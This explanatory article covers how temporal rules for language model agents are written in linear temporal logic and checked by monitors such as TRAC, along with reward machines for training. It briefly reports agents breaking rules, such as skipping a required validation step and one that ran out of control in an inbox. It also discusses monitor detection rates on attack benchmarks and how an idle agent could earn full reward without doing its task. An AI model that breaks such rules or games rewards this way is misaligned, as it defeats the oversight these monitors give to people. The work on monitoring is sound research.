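# Training language model agents to respect obligations that unfold over time

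## What a temporal obligation is and how it is written down

A temporal obligation is a rule whose breach depends on the order or timing of several events, not on one action alone. Examples are "do not ship the goods before the customer has paid", "issue no refunds after the account closes" and "answer a complaint within three days". Shops, banks and hospitals have long given such rules to their staff, and they now give them to AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. Someone then has to state each rule precisely enough for a program to check whether a given run kept it, and get the system to keep it, either by training it or by stopping it when it is about to break the rule. The precise statement has to come first because training and blocking both depend on an accurate check. Most of the tools for writing such statements come from a logic that computer scientists adopted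 in the 1970s to reason about operating systems.

A language model agent is a language model that works on a task in a loop. The model writes a structured request, such as one to send an email or delete a file. Ordinary software carries out the request and returns a result, which the model reads before writing the next request. Each request is a tool call, which consists of the name of a tool and values for its arguments. The trace is the recorded sequence of messages, tool calls and results. In *MENTOR*, Anand, Chatzi and colleagues (2026) write a trace as the task in plain language, followed by alternating calls and results until the agent makes a special call that ends the run.

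### Why checking single actions is not enough

Many safeguards for agents check each tool call separately. They check whether the agent may use the tool, whether the address is on an approved list, or whether the amount is under a limit. The results don't depend on what happened earlier, so these checks cannot enforce the shipping rule. The call to ship an order is identical whether or not the order has been paid for.

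*VIGIL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives a less obvious case from a recorded run. An agent had to turn dashcam video into masks that mark moving objects, for use by a self-driving car's planning software. It first estimated the camera's own motion, and the rules required that estimate to be validated before any later step used it. The agent passed the estimate straight to the mask generator, then ran a format check on the finished mask, which passed. Every call was well formed and authorised, but the run broke the rules because no validation took place between the estimate and the mask generation.

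Li and colleagues built a checker that reads the whole trace and compared it with tools that allow or block individual calls. On 152 labelled runs, it caught 95.8% of the violations, and 89.6% of its alarms were correct. Its F1 score, which combines those two rates, was 15.8 points higher than that of the next best tool. They then ran it on 216 executions of skill packages (bundles of instructions and tools for agents) from companies such as NVIDIA and Databricks, and confirmed violations in 34, about one in six. They also mention an agent that went out of control in a researcher's inbox, where the rule was to ask before acting.

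### Four rules and their formulas

Linear temporal logic, or LTL, is a formal language for statements about sequences of events. Its building blocks are propositions, short names for things that are true or false at each step of a trace: *ship*, *paid*, *refund*. The usual connectives carry over (¬ for "not", ∨ for "or", → for "if … then"), and a handful of operators look along the trace:

- G φ, "always", holds at a step if φ holds at that step and at every later one.
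- F φ, "eventually", holds if φ holds at that step or at some later one.
- φ U ψ, "until", holds if ψ comes true at that step or later and φ holds at every step before it does.
- φ W ψ, "weak until", makes the same demand on φ but does not promise that ψ will come. If ψ never comes, φ has to hold throughout.

The operators F, G and W are defined from until (U). F φ is short for "true U φ", G φ for ¬F¬φ, and φ W ψ for (φ U ψ) ∨ G φ. One further operator is X ("next"), and X φ holds if φ holds at the following step.

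Before a formula can be applied to an agent, part of the checker has to decide which propositions are true at each step. *Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith, 2026) calls this part the labelling function. It may only need to read a status field to label *paid*, but to label *answered* it has to judge whether an email really deals with the complaint, and a mistake there can make the checker's verdict wrong.

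An ordering rule requires one event to come before another. Alamdari and colleagues use the example of a shop assistant that must not ship a product until after payment, which in LTL is

¬ship W paid.

The formula uses W rather than U because U would also require the payment to arrive, so an agent that correctly held back the goods would violate the rule if the customer never paid. A confirmation rule, which requires a person's approval before a named action, has the same form: ¬delete W approved.

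A standing prohibition is a ban that holds from some point on. "No refunds after the account closes" becomes

G(closed → G ¬refund).

The outer G makes the rule apply wherever in the trace the closing occurs, and the inner G carries the ban forward from there.

A response duty is a duty to do something later, which an earlier event creates:

G(complaint → F answered).

Nothing in this formula limits the delay. An answer a thousand steps later satisfies it as well as an immediate one.

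A deadline limits how long an obligation can go unmet. F≤3 answered, evaluated at the step when the complaint arrives, requires an answer at that step or one of the next three. LTL has no built-in counter, but it can express a bound in steps by nesting "next" operators: answered ∨ X(answered ∨ X(answered ∨ X answered)). Steps of a trace have no fixed length, since one tool call may return in a second and the next may take a day, so a deadline in seconds or hours requires timestamps in the trace and a logic that attaches time intervals to its operators.

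### One run, four verdicts

Suppose a shop's agent produces a trace of six steps: a complaint arrives, the agent ships the goods, payment comes in, the agent answers the complaint, closes the account, and issues a refund. A monitor is a program that reads such a trace step by step and reports the status of a rule after each step. Alamdari and colleagues use three verdicts: "satisfied" if every possible continuation of the trace would satisfy the rule, "violated" if every continuation would break it, and undecided otherwise.

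| Step | Event | Ordering rule | Standing prohibition | Response duty | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | complaint | undecided | undecided | undecided | undecided |
| 2 | ship | violated | undecided | undecided | undecided |
| 3 | payment | violated | undecided | undecided | undecided |
| 4 | answer | violated | undecided | undecided | satisfied |
| 5 | close | violated | undecided | undecided | satisfied |
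| 6 | refund | violated | violated | undecided | satisfied |
| run ends | | violated | violated | satisfied | satisfied |

The agent breaks the ordering rule at step 2, and the payment at step 3 cannot undo the violation. The prohibition takes effect when the agent closes the account at step 5, and the agent breaks it by issuing the refund at step 6. It would have kept this rule if it had issued the refund before closing the account. The agent meets the deadline by answering the complaint at step 4, three steps after the complaint and the latest step allowed.

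The response duty stays undecided even after the agent has answered, because the formula covers all complaints and a second one could still arrive and go unanswered. The deadline column would also stay undecided if its rule were G(complaint → F≤3 answered). It reaches "satisfied" at step 4 only because it tracks this one complaint.

"Undecided" therefore covers two situations. In *Monitoring Constraints and Metaconstraints with Temporal Logics on Finite Traces*, De Giacomo, De Masellis and colleagues (2020) call a rule temporarily satisfied when the trace so far would pass if it stopped now, and temporarily violated when it would fail now but could still recover. The response duty is temporarily violated from step 1 to step 3, while the customer waits, and temporarily satisfied from step 4 on. Anand and colleagues call the waiting state an open duty.

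These monitors are small machines. Every LTL formula over finite traces has an equivalent finite-state automaton, a fact that *Direct Encoding of Declare Constraints in ASP* (2024) also builds on. The automaton for the standing prohibition needs three states: account open, account closed with no refund since, and rule broken. Closing the account moves it from the first state to the second, and a refund then moves it to the third, which no later event can undo. The response duty needs only two states, "nothing owed" and "answer owed". A complaint moves the automaton to "answer owed" and an answer moves it back. Neither state is permanent, so the monitor can never reach a final verdict while the run continues. De Giacomo and colleagues show that, in general, the verdict for each state can be determined from whether the trace would pass if it stopped there and whether states with the opposite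 answer remain reachable.

### Safety and liveness

The contrast between the prohibition and the response duty matches an old distinction in computer science between safety and liveness properties. A safety property requires that something bad never happens, and a liveness property requires that something good eventually happens. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) gives exact definitions of both. A property is a safety property if every execution that violates it does so at an identifiable point, after which no continuation can undo the violation. A property is a liveness property if every finite beginning of an execution can be continued in a way that satisfies it, so no finite observation can refute it.

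By these definitions, the ordering rule and the standing prohibition are safety properties. The response duty is a liveness property, because a complaint could still be answered at the next step however long it has waited. Some rules combine the two. Alpern and Schneider give "until" as an example. The formula ¬ship U paid forbids shipping before payment, which is safety, and requires that payment eventually happen, which is liveness. They also proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property, so any rule can be split into these two parts.

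A deadline turns the liveness property into a safety property. If the agent must answer within three steps of the complaint, a monitor can detect a breach during the run, as soon as the third step passes without an answer, because nothing the agent does afterwards can undo it. The deadline is stricter than the unbounded duty, and any run that meets it also fulfils that duty.

This affects enforcement. Li and colleagues recall Schneider's result that monitors that watch a system and halt it before a forbidden step can enforce only safety properties. Blocking suits the shipping rule very well. It does little for an unanswered complaint, because the fault is an omission and there is no call to block. The deadline is an intermediate case. A blocker could in principle enforce a limit counted in steps by refusing every call except the answer once only one permitted step is left, but it can't enforce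 a limit in hours this way, because time passes even while calls are refused.

### What changes when traces end

The definitions above assume, as LTL originally did, that executions go on forever, but an agent's execution ends. In *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces* (2013), De Giacomo and Vardi worked out how the logic changes when every trace has a last step. The syntax stays the same, but "always" now means "until the end of the trace", "eventually" means "before the trace is over", and some familiar formulas change their meaning.

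On an infinite trace, G F answered means that answers keep coming forever. On a finite trace, F answered must also hold at the last step, which has no steps after it, so the whole formula means only that the last step is an answer. F G answered means the same thing on a finite trace. De Giacomo and Vardi conclude that nesting "always" and "eventually" directly has no useful meaning on finite traces. Nesting them through a condition is still useful. For example, G(complaint → F answered) means that every complaint gets an answer by the end of the run.

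"Next" needs care as well, since the last step has no next step. Suppose a stricter confirmation rule says that each deletion uses up its approval, so the following deletion needs a new one. The natural way to write this is to add G(delete → X(¬delete W approved)) to the rule for the first deletion. But if the agent's final action is a properly approved deletion, X is false because there is no next step, and the formula is violated even though the agent followed the rule. De Giacomo and colleagues include a weak "next" for such cases, which is automatically true at the end of the trace. For a deadline, the strict version is usually the right one. If an agent ends its run one step after a complaint without answering it, that should count as a violation even though the three steps have not elapsed.

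*First-order Temporal Logic on Finite Traces* (2022) discusses a test for whether the choice of semantics matters to a given rule. A rule passes if its verdict on a finite trace stays the same when the trace is extended forever with steps in which nothing happens. F answered passes because the empty steps contain no answers, but F ¬answered fails because the empty steps make it true whatever happened in the run. All four rules in the table pass, so their formulas mean the same on a finished run as on that run followed by endless empty steps.

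The finite and infinite readings differ in practice in when they give a verdict. On a finite trace, every rule is settled when the run ends, and any duty still open becomes a breach. The monitor of Alamdari and colleagues, which quantifies over infinite continuations, would never reach a verdict on an unanswered complaint. Anand and colleagues use the finite reading, as do Li and colleagues, whose system checks prohibitions and preconditions before each call but judges duties that depend on a later step only when the run ends. Li and colleagues list the response pattern among "finite-trace safety patterns", which conflicts with Alpern and Schneider's usage but makes sense if the end of the run counts as the point of breach. A verdict at that point comes too late for anyone to tell the agent to answer the customer.

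### Rules that are kept because nothing happened

The formula G(complaint → F answered) is true of a run in which no customer complains. Logicians call this vacuous satisfaction, meaning that the rule holds without anyone acting to keep it because its condition never arises. Alpern and Schneider use such a run, in which neither the triggering event nor the response ever happens, in one of their proofs. Lamport's *Session 9 Liveness* gives a similar example for prohibitions. The rule that two processes never enter a critical section together is trivially true of an algorithm in which no process ever enters it. A critical section is a part of a program that only one process may run at a time.

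This matters in practice for agents, because an agent that does nothing keeps both the ordering rule and the standing prohibition. Anand and colleagues meet the problem in a manual for booking business trips, which requires a distance check before any booking and forbids flights for short distances. An agent could check the distance, stop, and break neither rule. They therefore add another formula that requires a successful booking before the run ends. Any scheme that rewards an agent for keeping prohibitions needs something similar, or an agent that does nothing will receive the full reward.

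Vacuity also inflates compliance rates. Suppose 90 of 100 test runs contain no complaint, and the agent ignores the complaint in 5 of the other 10. The response duty then holds in 95% of all runs, but in only half of the runs that contain a complaint.

### Where the notation came from, and what it leaves out

Pnueli (1977), in *The Temporal Logic of Programs*, brought these operators, G and F, into computer science by adapting one of the "tense logics" that philosophers had developed for reasoning about past and future. Pnueli wanted to reason about programs that are not supposed to stop. An operating system, for example, has no final output to compare with the right answer, so its correctness is described by properties such as "whenever a request arrives, the system eventually grants it", which is the response duty in its original setting. Pnueli reduced the existing notions of correctness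 to two, invariance (something holds throughout) and eventuality, and deliberately left aside whether a response takes ten milliseconds or ten seconds. Lamport (2010), in *Temporal Logic*, recalls that the idea first sounded like "yet another of the useless formalisms" that computer scientists were fond of, but says that going to the seminar on it was one of the best decisions he ever made.

Research on business processes extended the use of temporal logic from operating systems to office procedures. DECLARE, a workflow language from 2007, describes a process by its constraints and allows any course of events that satisfies them, whereas a flowchart prescribes each step. Its designers supplied ready-made patterns so that a manager could state a rule without writing logic. Two of these, "response" and "precedence", correspond to the response duty and the ordering rule above. De Giacomo and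 colleagues identify LTL on finite traces as the basis of the language. *Time to Reason* (2026), on training neural networks with temporal rules, takes its benchmark formulas from the DECLARE patterns.

LTL describes which runs are acceptable, but rulebooks usually contain more than this, such as permissions, which LTL cannot express. De Giacomo and Vardi point out that a formula can require an action's precondition to hold whenever the action occurs, but cannot state that the action is possible whenever the precondition holds, because such formulas describe only the run that actually takes place. Deontic logics take obligation and permission as their basic notions. In *Meeting the Deadline*, Dignum, Broersen and colleagues treat deadlines as part of the norms that govern organisations and contracts, alongside violations and sanctions. *Characterising Deadlines in Temporal Modal Defeasible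 Logic* (Governatori, Hulstijn and colleagues, 2007) classifies deadlines by whether the duty is to achieve something once or to maintain it throughout, whether a sanction follows a breach, and whether the duty persists after the deadline.

Persistence, meaning whether an obligation still holds after its deadline, is the feature most easily lost when an obligation is written as a formula. An unpaid invoice is still payable the day after it falls due, whereas a bid that misses the closing date for a tender is useless. The formula F≤3 answered does not distinguish these cases. Once the third step has passed without an answer, the verdict is permanently "violated", whether the agent answers one step late or never, so an agent trained on that verdict alone would have no reason to answer late. One remedy is to impose both the deadline and the unbounded response duty, so that a late answer violates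 the deadline but still satisfies the duty to respond. De Giacomo and colleagues offer a more flexible remedy, using constraints that take effect only when another constraint is permanently violated. With these, a manual can require an agent that misses the deadline to still answer and to report the delay to a supervisor.

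## TRAC: auditing a transcript for broken rules

TRAC (Temporal Rule Assessment and Compliance) checks an agent's transcript against rules written in LTL. Alamdari and colleagues at the University of Toronto presented it in June 2026 at FAccT, a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing. They designed it for companies that build products on a language model they did not train and cannot look inside, so it needs only the model's inputs and outputs. It can check the log of a finished run, which they call auditing, or check a live run step by step.

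TRAC uses a language model for only part of the audit. The model serves as the labelling function, or labeller, and a short symbolic procedure then works out the status of each rule from the labels. The simplest alternative, called LLM-as-a-judge, is to give a language model the transcript and the rules and ask which rules the agent broke. Alamdari and colleagues argue that language models recognise events well but reason poorly about their order and timing, and most of their experiments test that argument.

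### Rewriting the rule after each step

The symbolic procedure is LTL progression, which researchers in automated planning and software monitoring were already using. After each step, it rewrites a rule into what the rest of the run must satisfy. To do this, it separates what the rule requires at the current step from what it requires afterwards, fills in the labels for the current step, and simplifies. True means the run has satisfied the rule, and False means the run has violated it. With any other result, the rule is still undecided, and the result becomes the rule for the next step.

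"Do not ship until payment is confirmed" is ¬ship W paid in the notation above. Call this formula R. R holds if the payment is confirmed now, or if the agent does not ship now and R holds from the next step on. Progression therefore replaces R with

paid ∨ (¬ship ∧ R),

where *paid* and *ship* take their values at the current step. Suppose a customer asks a question at step 1, and at step 2 the agent either confirms the payment or ships the goods.

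| Step | paid | ship | Calculation | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: customer asks a question | false | false | False ∨ (True ∧ R) | R (undecided) |
| 2: agent confirms payment | true | false | True ∨ (True ∧ R) | True (satisfied) |
| 2, alternatively: agent ships | false | true | False ∨ (False ∧ R) | False (violated) |

The question doesn't change the rule. Once the agent has confirmed the payment, the rule is satisfied and the agent may ship. If the agent ships before confirming the payment, the formula becomes False.

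Other rules grow longer for a while. After a complaint, progression turns the response duty G(complaint → F answered) into

F answered ∧ G(complaint → F answered).

F answered represents the reply the agent now owes. The rest is the original rule, which still applies to later complaints. When the agent replies, F answered becomes True and only the original rule is left.

Alamdari and colleagues prefer progression to an automaton, which could track the same rules, because the remaining formula is readable. An auditor can see which obligations remain, and software can translate the formula into English and add it to the agent's prompt. Progression also keeps each rule separate, so a company can add or drop one without rebuilding the monitor. TRAC records every step at which a formula changed, along with the labels that changed it, so someone who disputes a verdict can check the evidence.

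### What the soundness proof covers

Alamdari and colleagues prove that every final verdict of "violated" or "satisfied" that TRAC reports is correct, provided the labeller never assigns a false proposition and never omits a relevant true one.

The proof does not cover the verdict "undecided". TRAC can return it even when the outcome is already fixed, because progression does not test whether the remaining formula is satisfiable. For example, suppose a shop combines the rules "refund every returned item" and "issue no refunds after the account closes" into one formula. If a customer returns an item and the account closes before the refund, the remaining formula contains F refund ∧ G ¬refund. No future can satisfy both parts, but neither part is False by itself, so TRAC continues to return "undecided". Alamdari and colleagues cite an earlier argument that such cases are rare in real specifications.

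Basic TRAC also stops reporting on a rule once it reaches a final verdict. The variant used for audits restores the original rule after each final verdict, so that it can count repeated violations. The exact meaning of a label matters more with this variant. Suppose *paid* is true only at the moment of payment. The payment satisfies the shipping rule, TRAC restores the rule, and the next shipment counts as a violation even though the customer has paid. To avoid this, *paid* has to mean "the customer has paid" and stay true after the payment.

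### The comparison with judges

The comparison used three simulated settings. In Trucks, a delivery problem from a planning competition, the agent delivers 20 packages under 27 rules. Some rules set the order of deliveries, and others forbid loading the same package twice. In TextWorld, a text-based cooking game, the agent must examine each item immediately after taking it, and may take the knife only if it cuts something within the next four steps. ScienceWorld simulates school science experiments, and one of its rules requires the agent to measure a substance's temperature before putting the substance in a box. The agents were several language models, which had the rules in their prompts but could still break them.

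The models that audited the logs ranged from Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model, to Gemini 2.5 Pro. When used as judges, they received the log and the rules in English. Some versions added examples of compliance and violation, and one version also gave them the correct labels for every step. The models only supplied labels to TRAC when they were used as labellers. Alamdari and colleagues compared the methods by their F1 scores over 40 runs.

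TRAC performed best in all three settings. With TRAC, even small labellers matched or beat the largest models used as judges. Alamdari and colleagues chart the F1 scores without printing the values, so readers can see the ranking but can only estimate the margins.

The best evidence for this explanation comes from the judges that were given correct event labels. They no longer had to recognise any events, but the labels did not reliably raise their scores, and TRAC outscored them even though its labels contained mistakes. This suggests that the judges' main weakness was working out what the sequence of events meant for the rules.

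The scoring favours TRAC in one respect, because the correct answers come from TRAC itself, run with perfect labels. A judge therefore loses points if it reads an English rule differently from the formula or blames the wrong step. In a further test that partly answers this objection, Alamdari and colleagues gave models seven kinds of rule in loose English, in precise English, and in precise English with the LTL formula attached. No version reliably improved accuracy across models and rules, so vague wording probably explains little of the gap.

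### What makes a judge fail

To test temporal reasoning alone, they generated artificial traces. Each step names a random animal, colour, shape and number, as in "Observed a red oval (number 19) alongside a deer". These steps are trivial to label, and because the details are random, a model cannot rely on knowing, say, that a payment usually follows an invoice. The models only had to say whether a complete trace satisfied a rule. Half of the traces did, so guessing would score 50%.

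The simple rule was F(A ∧ X F B), meaning that A must happen and B must happen at some later step. The complex rule was a branching tree with 16 alternative sequences of events, all ending in the same event. The gap between A and B ranged from 1 step to 1,000. On the simple rule, smaller models started to fail at a gap of about 10 and their accuracy fell almost to chance, while frontier models stayed accurate. On the complex rule, frontier models also became less accurate as the gap grew, and the accuracy of smaller models fell to chance.

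Adding rules had a similar effect. When the number of rules to check at once rose from 1 to 20, smaller models became less accurate even on simple rules, and frontier models became less accurate on complex ones. In a third test, each step described several numbered entities, but the rule concerned only particular ones, so the models had more propositions to keep apart. Smaller models again got worse on the simple rule, while frontier models got worse only on the complex one.

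Two of these tests changed more than one thing at once. The traces became longer as the gap grew, so the distance test can't separate the effects of distance and length. In the test with several complex rules, the typical gap between events rose from about 23 steps with one rule to 117 with five, then fell to 40 with twenty. Distance may therefore explain some of the drop in performance between one rule and five. These tests didn't include TRAC, because it would make no mistakes with correct labels.

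### Newer judges

The frontier models in this study, which include GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, were tested without tools. Both were released in 2025, and much stronger models are now available. In the controlled tests, larger models handled longer gaps and more rules than smaller ones could, so newer judges may well handle rules on which these failed. However, nothing in the tests suggests that the decline disappears altogether.

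How a judge is set up also makes a large difference. In *What is Your Agent's GPA?* (2025), a new set of judges located 86% of the errors that human annotators had marked in a collection of agent traces, while an earlier judge located 49% of them. These were agent errors in general, not specifically breaches of temporal rules.

Elkoussy and Perez (2026), in *AgentLTL*, also compute a compliance score without an LLM judge. Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026), in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, do without one too, by compiling rules into automata. They describe the result as "competitive" with LLM judges and other safeguards on four benchmarks, a more modest claim than the one for TRAC. They put more weight on getting the same verdict every time and on a much shorter delay per call.

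A judge that can run code might avoid the problem by labelling the events itself and writing a short program to check their order, much as TRAC divides the work. Alamdari and colleagues mention monitors written by language models as future work.

### Predicting a violation and stepping in

An audit can find a violation, such as a shipment sent too early, only after it has happened, so Alamdari and colleagues added a predictor to TRAC. At each step, the predictor samples possible continuations from the model (three steps ahead in the experiments) and calculates the share that would break a rule. If that share reaches a set threshold, the monitor intervenes.

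They tried three interventions. Resampling generates five candidate actions and keeps the one with the fewest predicted violations. Prompting adds the remaining part of the threatened rule to the agent's prompt, in English, with an instruction to double-check. Substitution takes the next action from a copy of the same model that has instructions to follow the rules but none to do the task. In MENTOR, Anand and colleagues instead block the tool call outright.

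Alamdari and colleagues ran each method 40 times in each of the same three settings, with some changes to the tasks and rules. They chose models that would still break rules fairly often, even though the agents saw the rules at every step. For every pairing of model and setting, at least one intervention lowered the violation rate, and task reward did not fall significantly. The paper again charts the results without giving before-and-after percentages.

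"At least one" is a fairly low standard. A company would still have to find out which intervention helps its own agent, and the best of three noisy results will tend to look better than it is. The predictor samples the model's next steps without any new input from the environment. That may work for an agent carrying out a fixed plan, but it is less suitable when the next step depends on whether a customer's payment goes through. Because the models were chosen for their tendency to break rules, the test doesn't show how much the interventions would help an agent that rarely breaks them.

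### When the labels are wrong

The labellers in these experiments did not meet the condition of the soundness theorem. In ScienceWorld, they were right 98% to 99% of the time. In TextWorld, Qwen 7B reached 87% and the larger models 98% or 99%. In Trucks, every model scored between 77% and 79% regardless of size, so the problem probably lay in the task. One possible reason is that Alamdari and colleagues asked the models whether an action satisfied a proposition, but whether part of the truck is free depends on everything the agent has loaded and unloaded before. TRAC still beat the judges in Trucks, but its verdicts there may not have been reliable.

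Even a low error rate adds up over a long run. A labeller that gets one label in a hundred wrong, with independent errors, has a 63% chance of making at least one error in a hundred labels. If it misses a payment, TRAC counts the agent's proper shipment as a violation. If it reports a payment that never happened, basic TRAC marks the shipping rule as satisfied for good and misses the real violation later. The variant that restores the rule can still catch that violation, as long as the labeller doesn't repeat the error. Alamdari and colleagues give this as one reason for restoring rules.

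Labelling by keyword can also go wrong. In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) ran a monitor on recorded benchmark runs and used keywords in tool names to recognise risky actions and approvals. They first treated the string "ack" as a sign of approval, but it also matched the names of unrelated tools for Slack, the messaging service. Their keywords also mislabelled read-only tools as approvals or payments. Correcting both errors raised the share of successful attacks that the monitor flagged in one benchmark from 61.6% to 70.1%. The keyword labels exactly matched hand-made ones for 47 of the 54 tool names they checked.

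Xiao and colleagues also label traces without a language model. Their propositions are fixed tests, such as whether the agent called a certain tool or whether an argument matches a pattern. The same trace therefore always gets the same labels, but pattern matching is a poor way to decide whether an email really answers a complaint.

### When the formula is too coarse or too strict

A formula with correct labels can still fail to express the intended rule. For example, ¬delete W approved permits any deletion after a single approval, even if the person approved deleting a different file. TRAC's logic has no variables for files or customers, so each one needs its own propositions. This is why the rules in Trucks name individual packages.

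Kekatos and colleagues use a richer logic that can state a rule for every payee. In one set of banking runs, a rule against all transfers flagged 79.2% of successful attacks and 44.0% of harmless runs. When they limited the rule to payees who did not appear in earlier account data, it still flagged 70.0% of the attacks but only 24.0% of the harmless runs, although the set had just 25 harmless runs.

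The survey *SoK* (2026) describes TemporalGuard, which labels messages and checks them much as TRAC does, but uses a logic for statements about the past. According to the survey, such a logic can't directly express a limit on the rate of false alarms over a moving window, because it has no arithmetic.

A rule can also be too strict. In *trajectory-judge* (2026), a rule that required a fixed sequence of steps caught all 50 planted cases of an agent using the wrong tool, with no false alarms on clean runs. But it also flagged 27 of 47 agent runs that the study's main checker had passed.

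### When the trace leaves out the event

A labeller can only mark what the trace contains. Kekatos and colleagues tested five general confirmation rules on recordings from AgentDojo and STAC, two benchmarks in which attackers try to get agents to do harm. Each rule requires an earlier approval for a type of risky action, such as deleting data or making a payment. The rules flagged 70.1% of successful attacks in AgentDojo and 71.8% of the attack sequences in STAC. They also flagged 36 of 123 harmless AgentDojo runs (29.3%), which Kekatos and colleagues consider too many for the rules to be used to block actions automatically.

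Most of the difficulty came from gaps in the recordings. None of the 6,899 AgentDojo runs recorded an explicit approval, and only 6 of the 483 STAC sequences did. Without recorded approvals, the rule "no payment without approval" becomes "no payment", and the monitor flags legitimate payments along with fraudulent ones. Kekatos and colleagues point out that a list of risky keywords would have given the same verdicts. Neither benchmark recorded timestamps, so a monitor could not have checked a deadline in hours.

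Better labelling could not have recovered approvals in AgentDojo, because the user sends only one message, at the start of each run, and never gets a chance to approve a proposed action. For comparison, Kekatos and colleagues looked at τ-bench, a benchmark for customer service agents whose policy requires the user's confirmation before the agent changes anything. Of its 1,980 recorded runs, 52.5% contained the user's explicit permission before such a change. A monitor could tell approved actions from unapproved ones in these recordings, but they contain no labelled attacks for measuring its detection rate.

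## Reward machines: rewards that depend on what happened earlier

TRAC reports whether an agent kept a rule, and its interventions steer a run without changing the underlying model. Training does change the model, but it requires someone to turn the rule into a reward. In reinforcement learning, an agent repeatedly observes the state of its environment, takes an action and receives a numerical reward. Its policy gives the probability of each action in each state, and training adjusts the policy to raise the expected total reward. Later rewards usually count for less. With a discount γ of 0.9, a reward of 1 is worth 0.9 if it comes one step later and 0.81 if two steps later. Standard algorithms assume the Markov property, which means that the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there.

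### Why the current state is not enough

Suppose a customer service agent has to follow the rule "refund only after verifying the customer's identity, and never after closing the case", and the state is just the page it has open. One agent verifies the identity, opens the order page and issues a refund. Another skips the check, opens the same page and issues the same refund. The last step is identical in both runs, so a reward that depends only on that step can't penalize the second agent without also penalizing the first.

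A reward that depends on earlier events is called non-Markovian. A developer could handle such a reward by adding a "verified" flag to the state by hand. A reward machine does this systematically for any rule a finite-state machine can track.

Toro Icarte and co-workers introduced reward machines at a conference in 2018, and *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) gives a fuller account. A reward machine has a finite set of states, including a starting state and possibly some final ones. A transition function gives the next state from the current state and the events that have just occurred. As in TRAC, a labelling function identifies those events. In the simple version, the reward function assigns a fixed number to each transition. In the general version, each machine state has its own reward function, so the reward can also depend on details such as how much force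 a robot uses.

The refund rule needs three states besides the end state: "unverified" (where the run starts), "verified" and "closed". Each cell of this table gives the next state and the reward.

| Current state | Agent verifies identity | Agent closes case | Agent issues refund |
|---|---|---|---|
| unverified | verified, 0 | closed, 0 | end, −1 |
| verified | verified, 0 | closed, 0 | end, +1 |
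| closed | closed, 0 | closed, 0 | end, −1 |

Any other event leaves the state unchanged and earns 0. The two runs now get different rewards for the same refund:

| Step | Careful run | State and reward | Careless run | State and reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | verify identity | verified, 0 | greet customer | unverified, 0 |
| 2 | open order page | verified, 0 | open order page | unverified, 0 |
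| 3 | refund | end, +1 | refund | end, −1 |

An agent that verifies the identity, closes the case and then issues a refund also gets −1. An agent that never issues a refund gets 0, so it can't earn the full reward by doing nothing.

### Pairing the two states

The Markov property holds again if the learning algorithm treats the page s and the machine state u together as one state. If action a moves the environment from s to s′ with probability p(s′ | s, a), then the pair (s, u) moves to (s′, u′) with the same probability, where u′ is the machine's next state. Both u′ and the reward depend only on u and the events on that step, so nothing earlier matters. Toro Icarte and colleagues note that every policy has the same expected return in the paired problem as in the original one, so any standard algorithm can learn from the pairs. The policy also needs the machine state as input, because the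 order page alone doesn't determine whether a refund is allowed.

A machine with finitely many states can only count up to a fixed limit. It can enforce "at most three refunds" by using one state for each number of refunds so far, but it cannot enforce "never more refunds than returned items" when the number of returns has no limit.

### Learning more from each step

Ordinary algorithms treat the reward as a black box, but the developer who wrote the machine can calculate the reward it would have given in any of its states. Toro Icarte and colleagues use this to generate counterfactual experience. After each real step, the algorithm calculates the reward and next machine state for every state the machine could have been in, and learns from all of them. One refund on the order page therefore provides three examples, with rewards of +1 from "verified", −1 from "unverified" and −1 from "closed".

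Toro Icarte and colleagues combine counterfactual experience with Q-learning, which estimates the long-run value of each action in each state. After each step, Q-learning moves the estimate towards the reward received plus the discounted value of the best next action. With counterfactual experience, it updates one estimate per machine state instead of just one. They prove that the combination still converges to an optimal policy when the estimates are stored in a table and the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often.

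The method assumes that the environment reacts the same way whatever state the reward machine is in. If the payment software itself rejects refunds for unverified customers, a successful refund is not evidence of what would have happened without the check. The environment's state would then have to include whether the customer has been verified.

### A numerical example of shaping

A reward that comes only at the end of a long run is hard to learn from, because an untrained agent may never reach it. Reward shaping adds smaller rewards along the way. In the potential-based form, each machine state u has a numerical potential Φ(u), and a step from u to u′ earns an extra reward of γΦ(u′) − Φ(u).

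Toro Icarte and colleagues calculate the potentials from the machine alone, as if the agent could choose each event directly. With a discount of 0.9, the best possible return in the refund machine is 1 from "verified", one step before the refund, and 0.9 from "unverified". They use the negatives of these values, −1 and −0.9, as the potentials and give final states a potential of 0.

| Step | Original reward | Extra reward | Shaped reward |
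|---|---|---|---|
| stay unverified | 0 | 0.9 × (−0.9) + 0.9 = 0.09 | 0.09 |
| verify identity | 0 | 0.9 × (−1) + 0.9 = 0 | 0 |
| stay verified | 0 | 0.9 × (−1) + 1 = 0.1 | 0.1 |
| refund when verified | 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 | 2 |
| refund when unverified | −1 | 0 + 0.9 = 0.9 | −0.1 |

The agent now earns slightly more per step once it has verified the identity, so it gets a signal before it has issued any refund. The ranking of complete runs doesn't change, because the potentials in between cancel out and the discounted total of every run that reaches a final state rises by the same 0.9. The total for verifying and then refunding rises from 0.9 to 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, and the total for an immediate unverified refund rises from −1 to −0.1. A run that stops at a step limit must also count as ending with potential 0, or its total will change by a different amount.

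### The early experiments

Toro Icarte and colleagues tested these methods in small simulated worlds. In an office laid out as a grid, the agent had four tasks, such as delivering coffee without stepping on any decorations. Over 60 trials, Q-learning with counterfactual experience quickly learned to do all four optimally and far outperformed plain Q-learning on the paired states. The gap was larger in a Minecraft-like grid with ten crafting tasks, where rewards were rarer.

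They also tried a hierarchical method, which trains a separate policy for each transition of the machine and another policy to choose among them. It often learned faster at first but settled on worse solutions, because each policy learns to finish its own stage quickly, regardless of the next. In the office, the agent went to the nearest coffee machine even when a more distant one made the whole delivery shorter.

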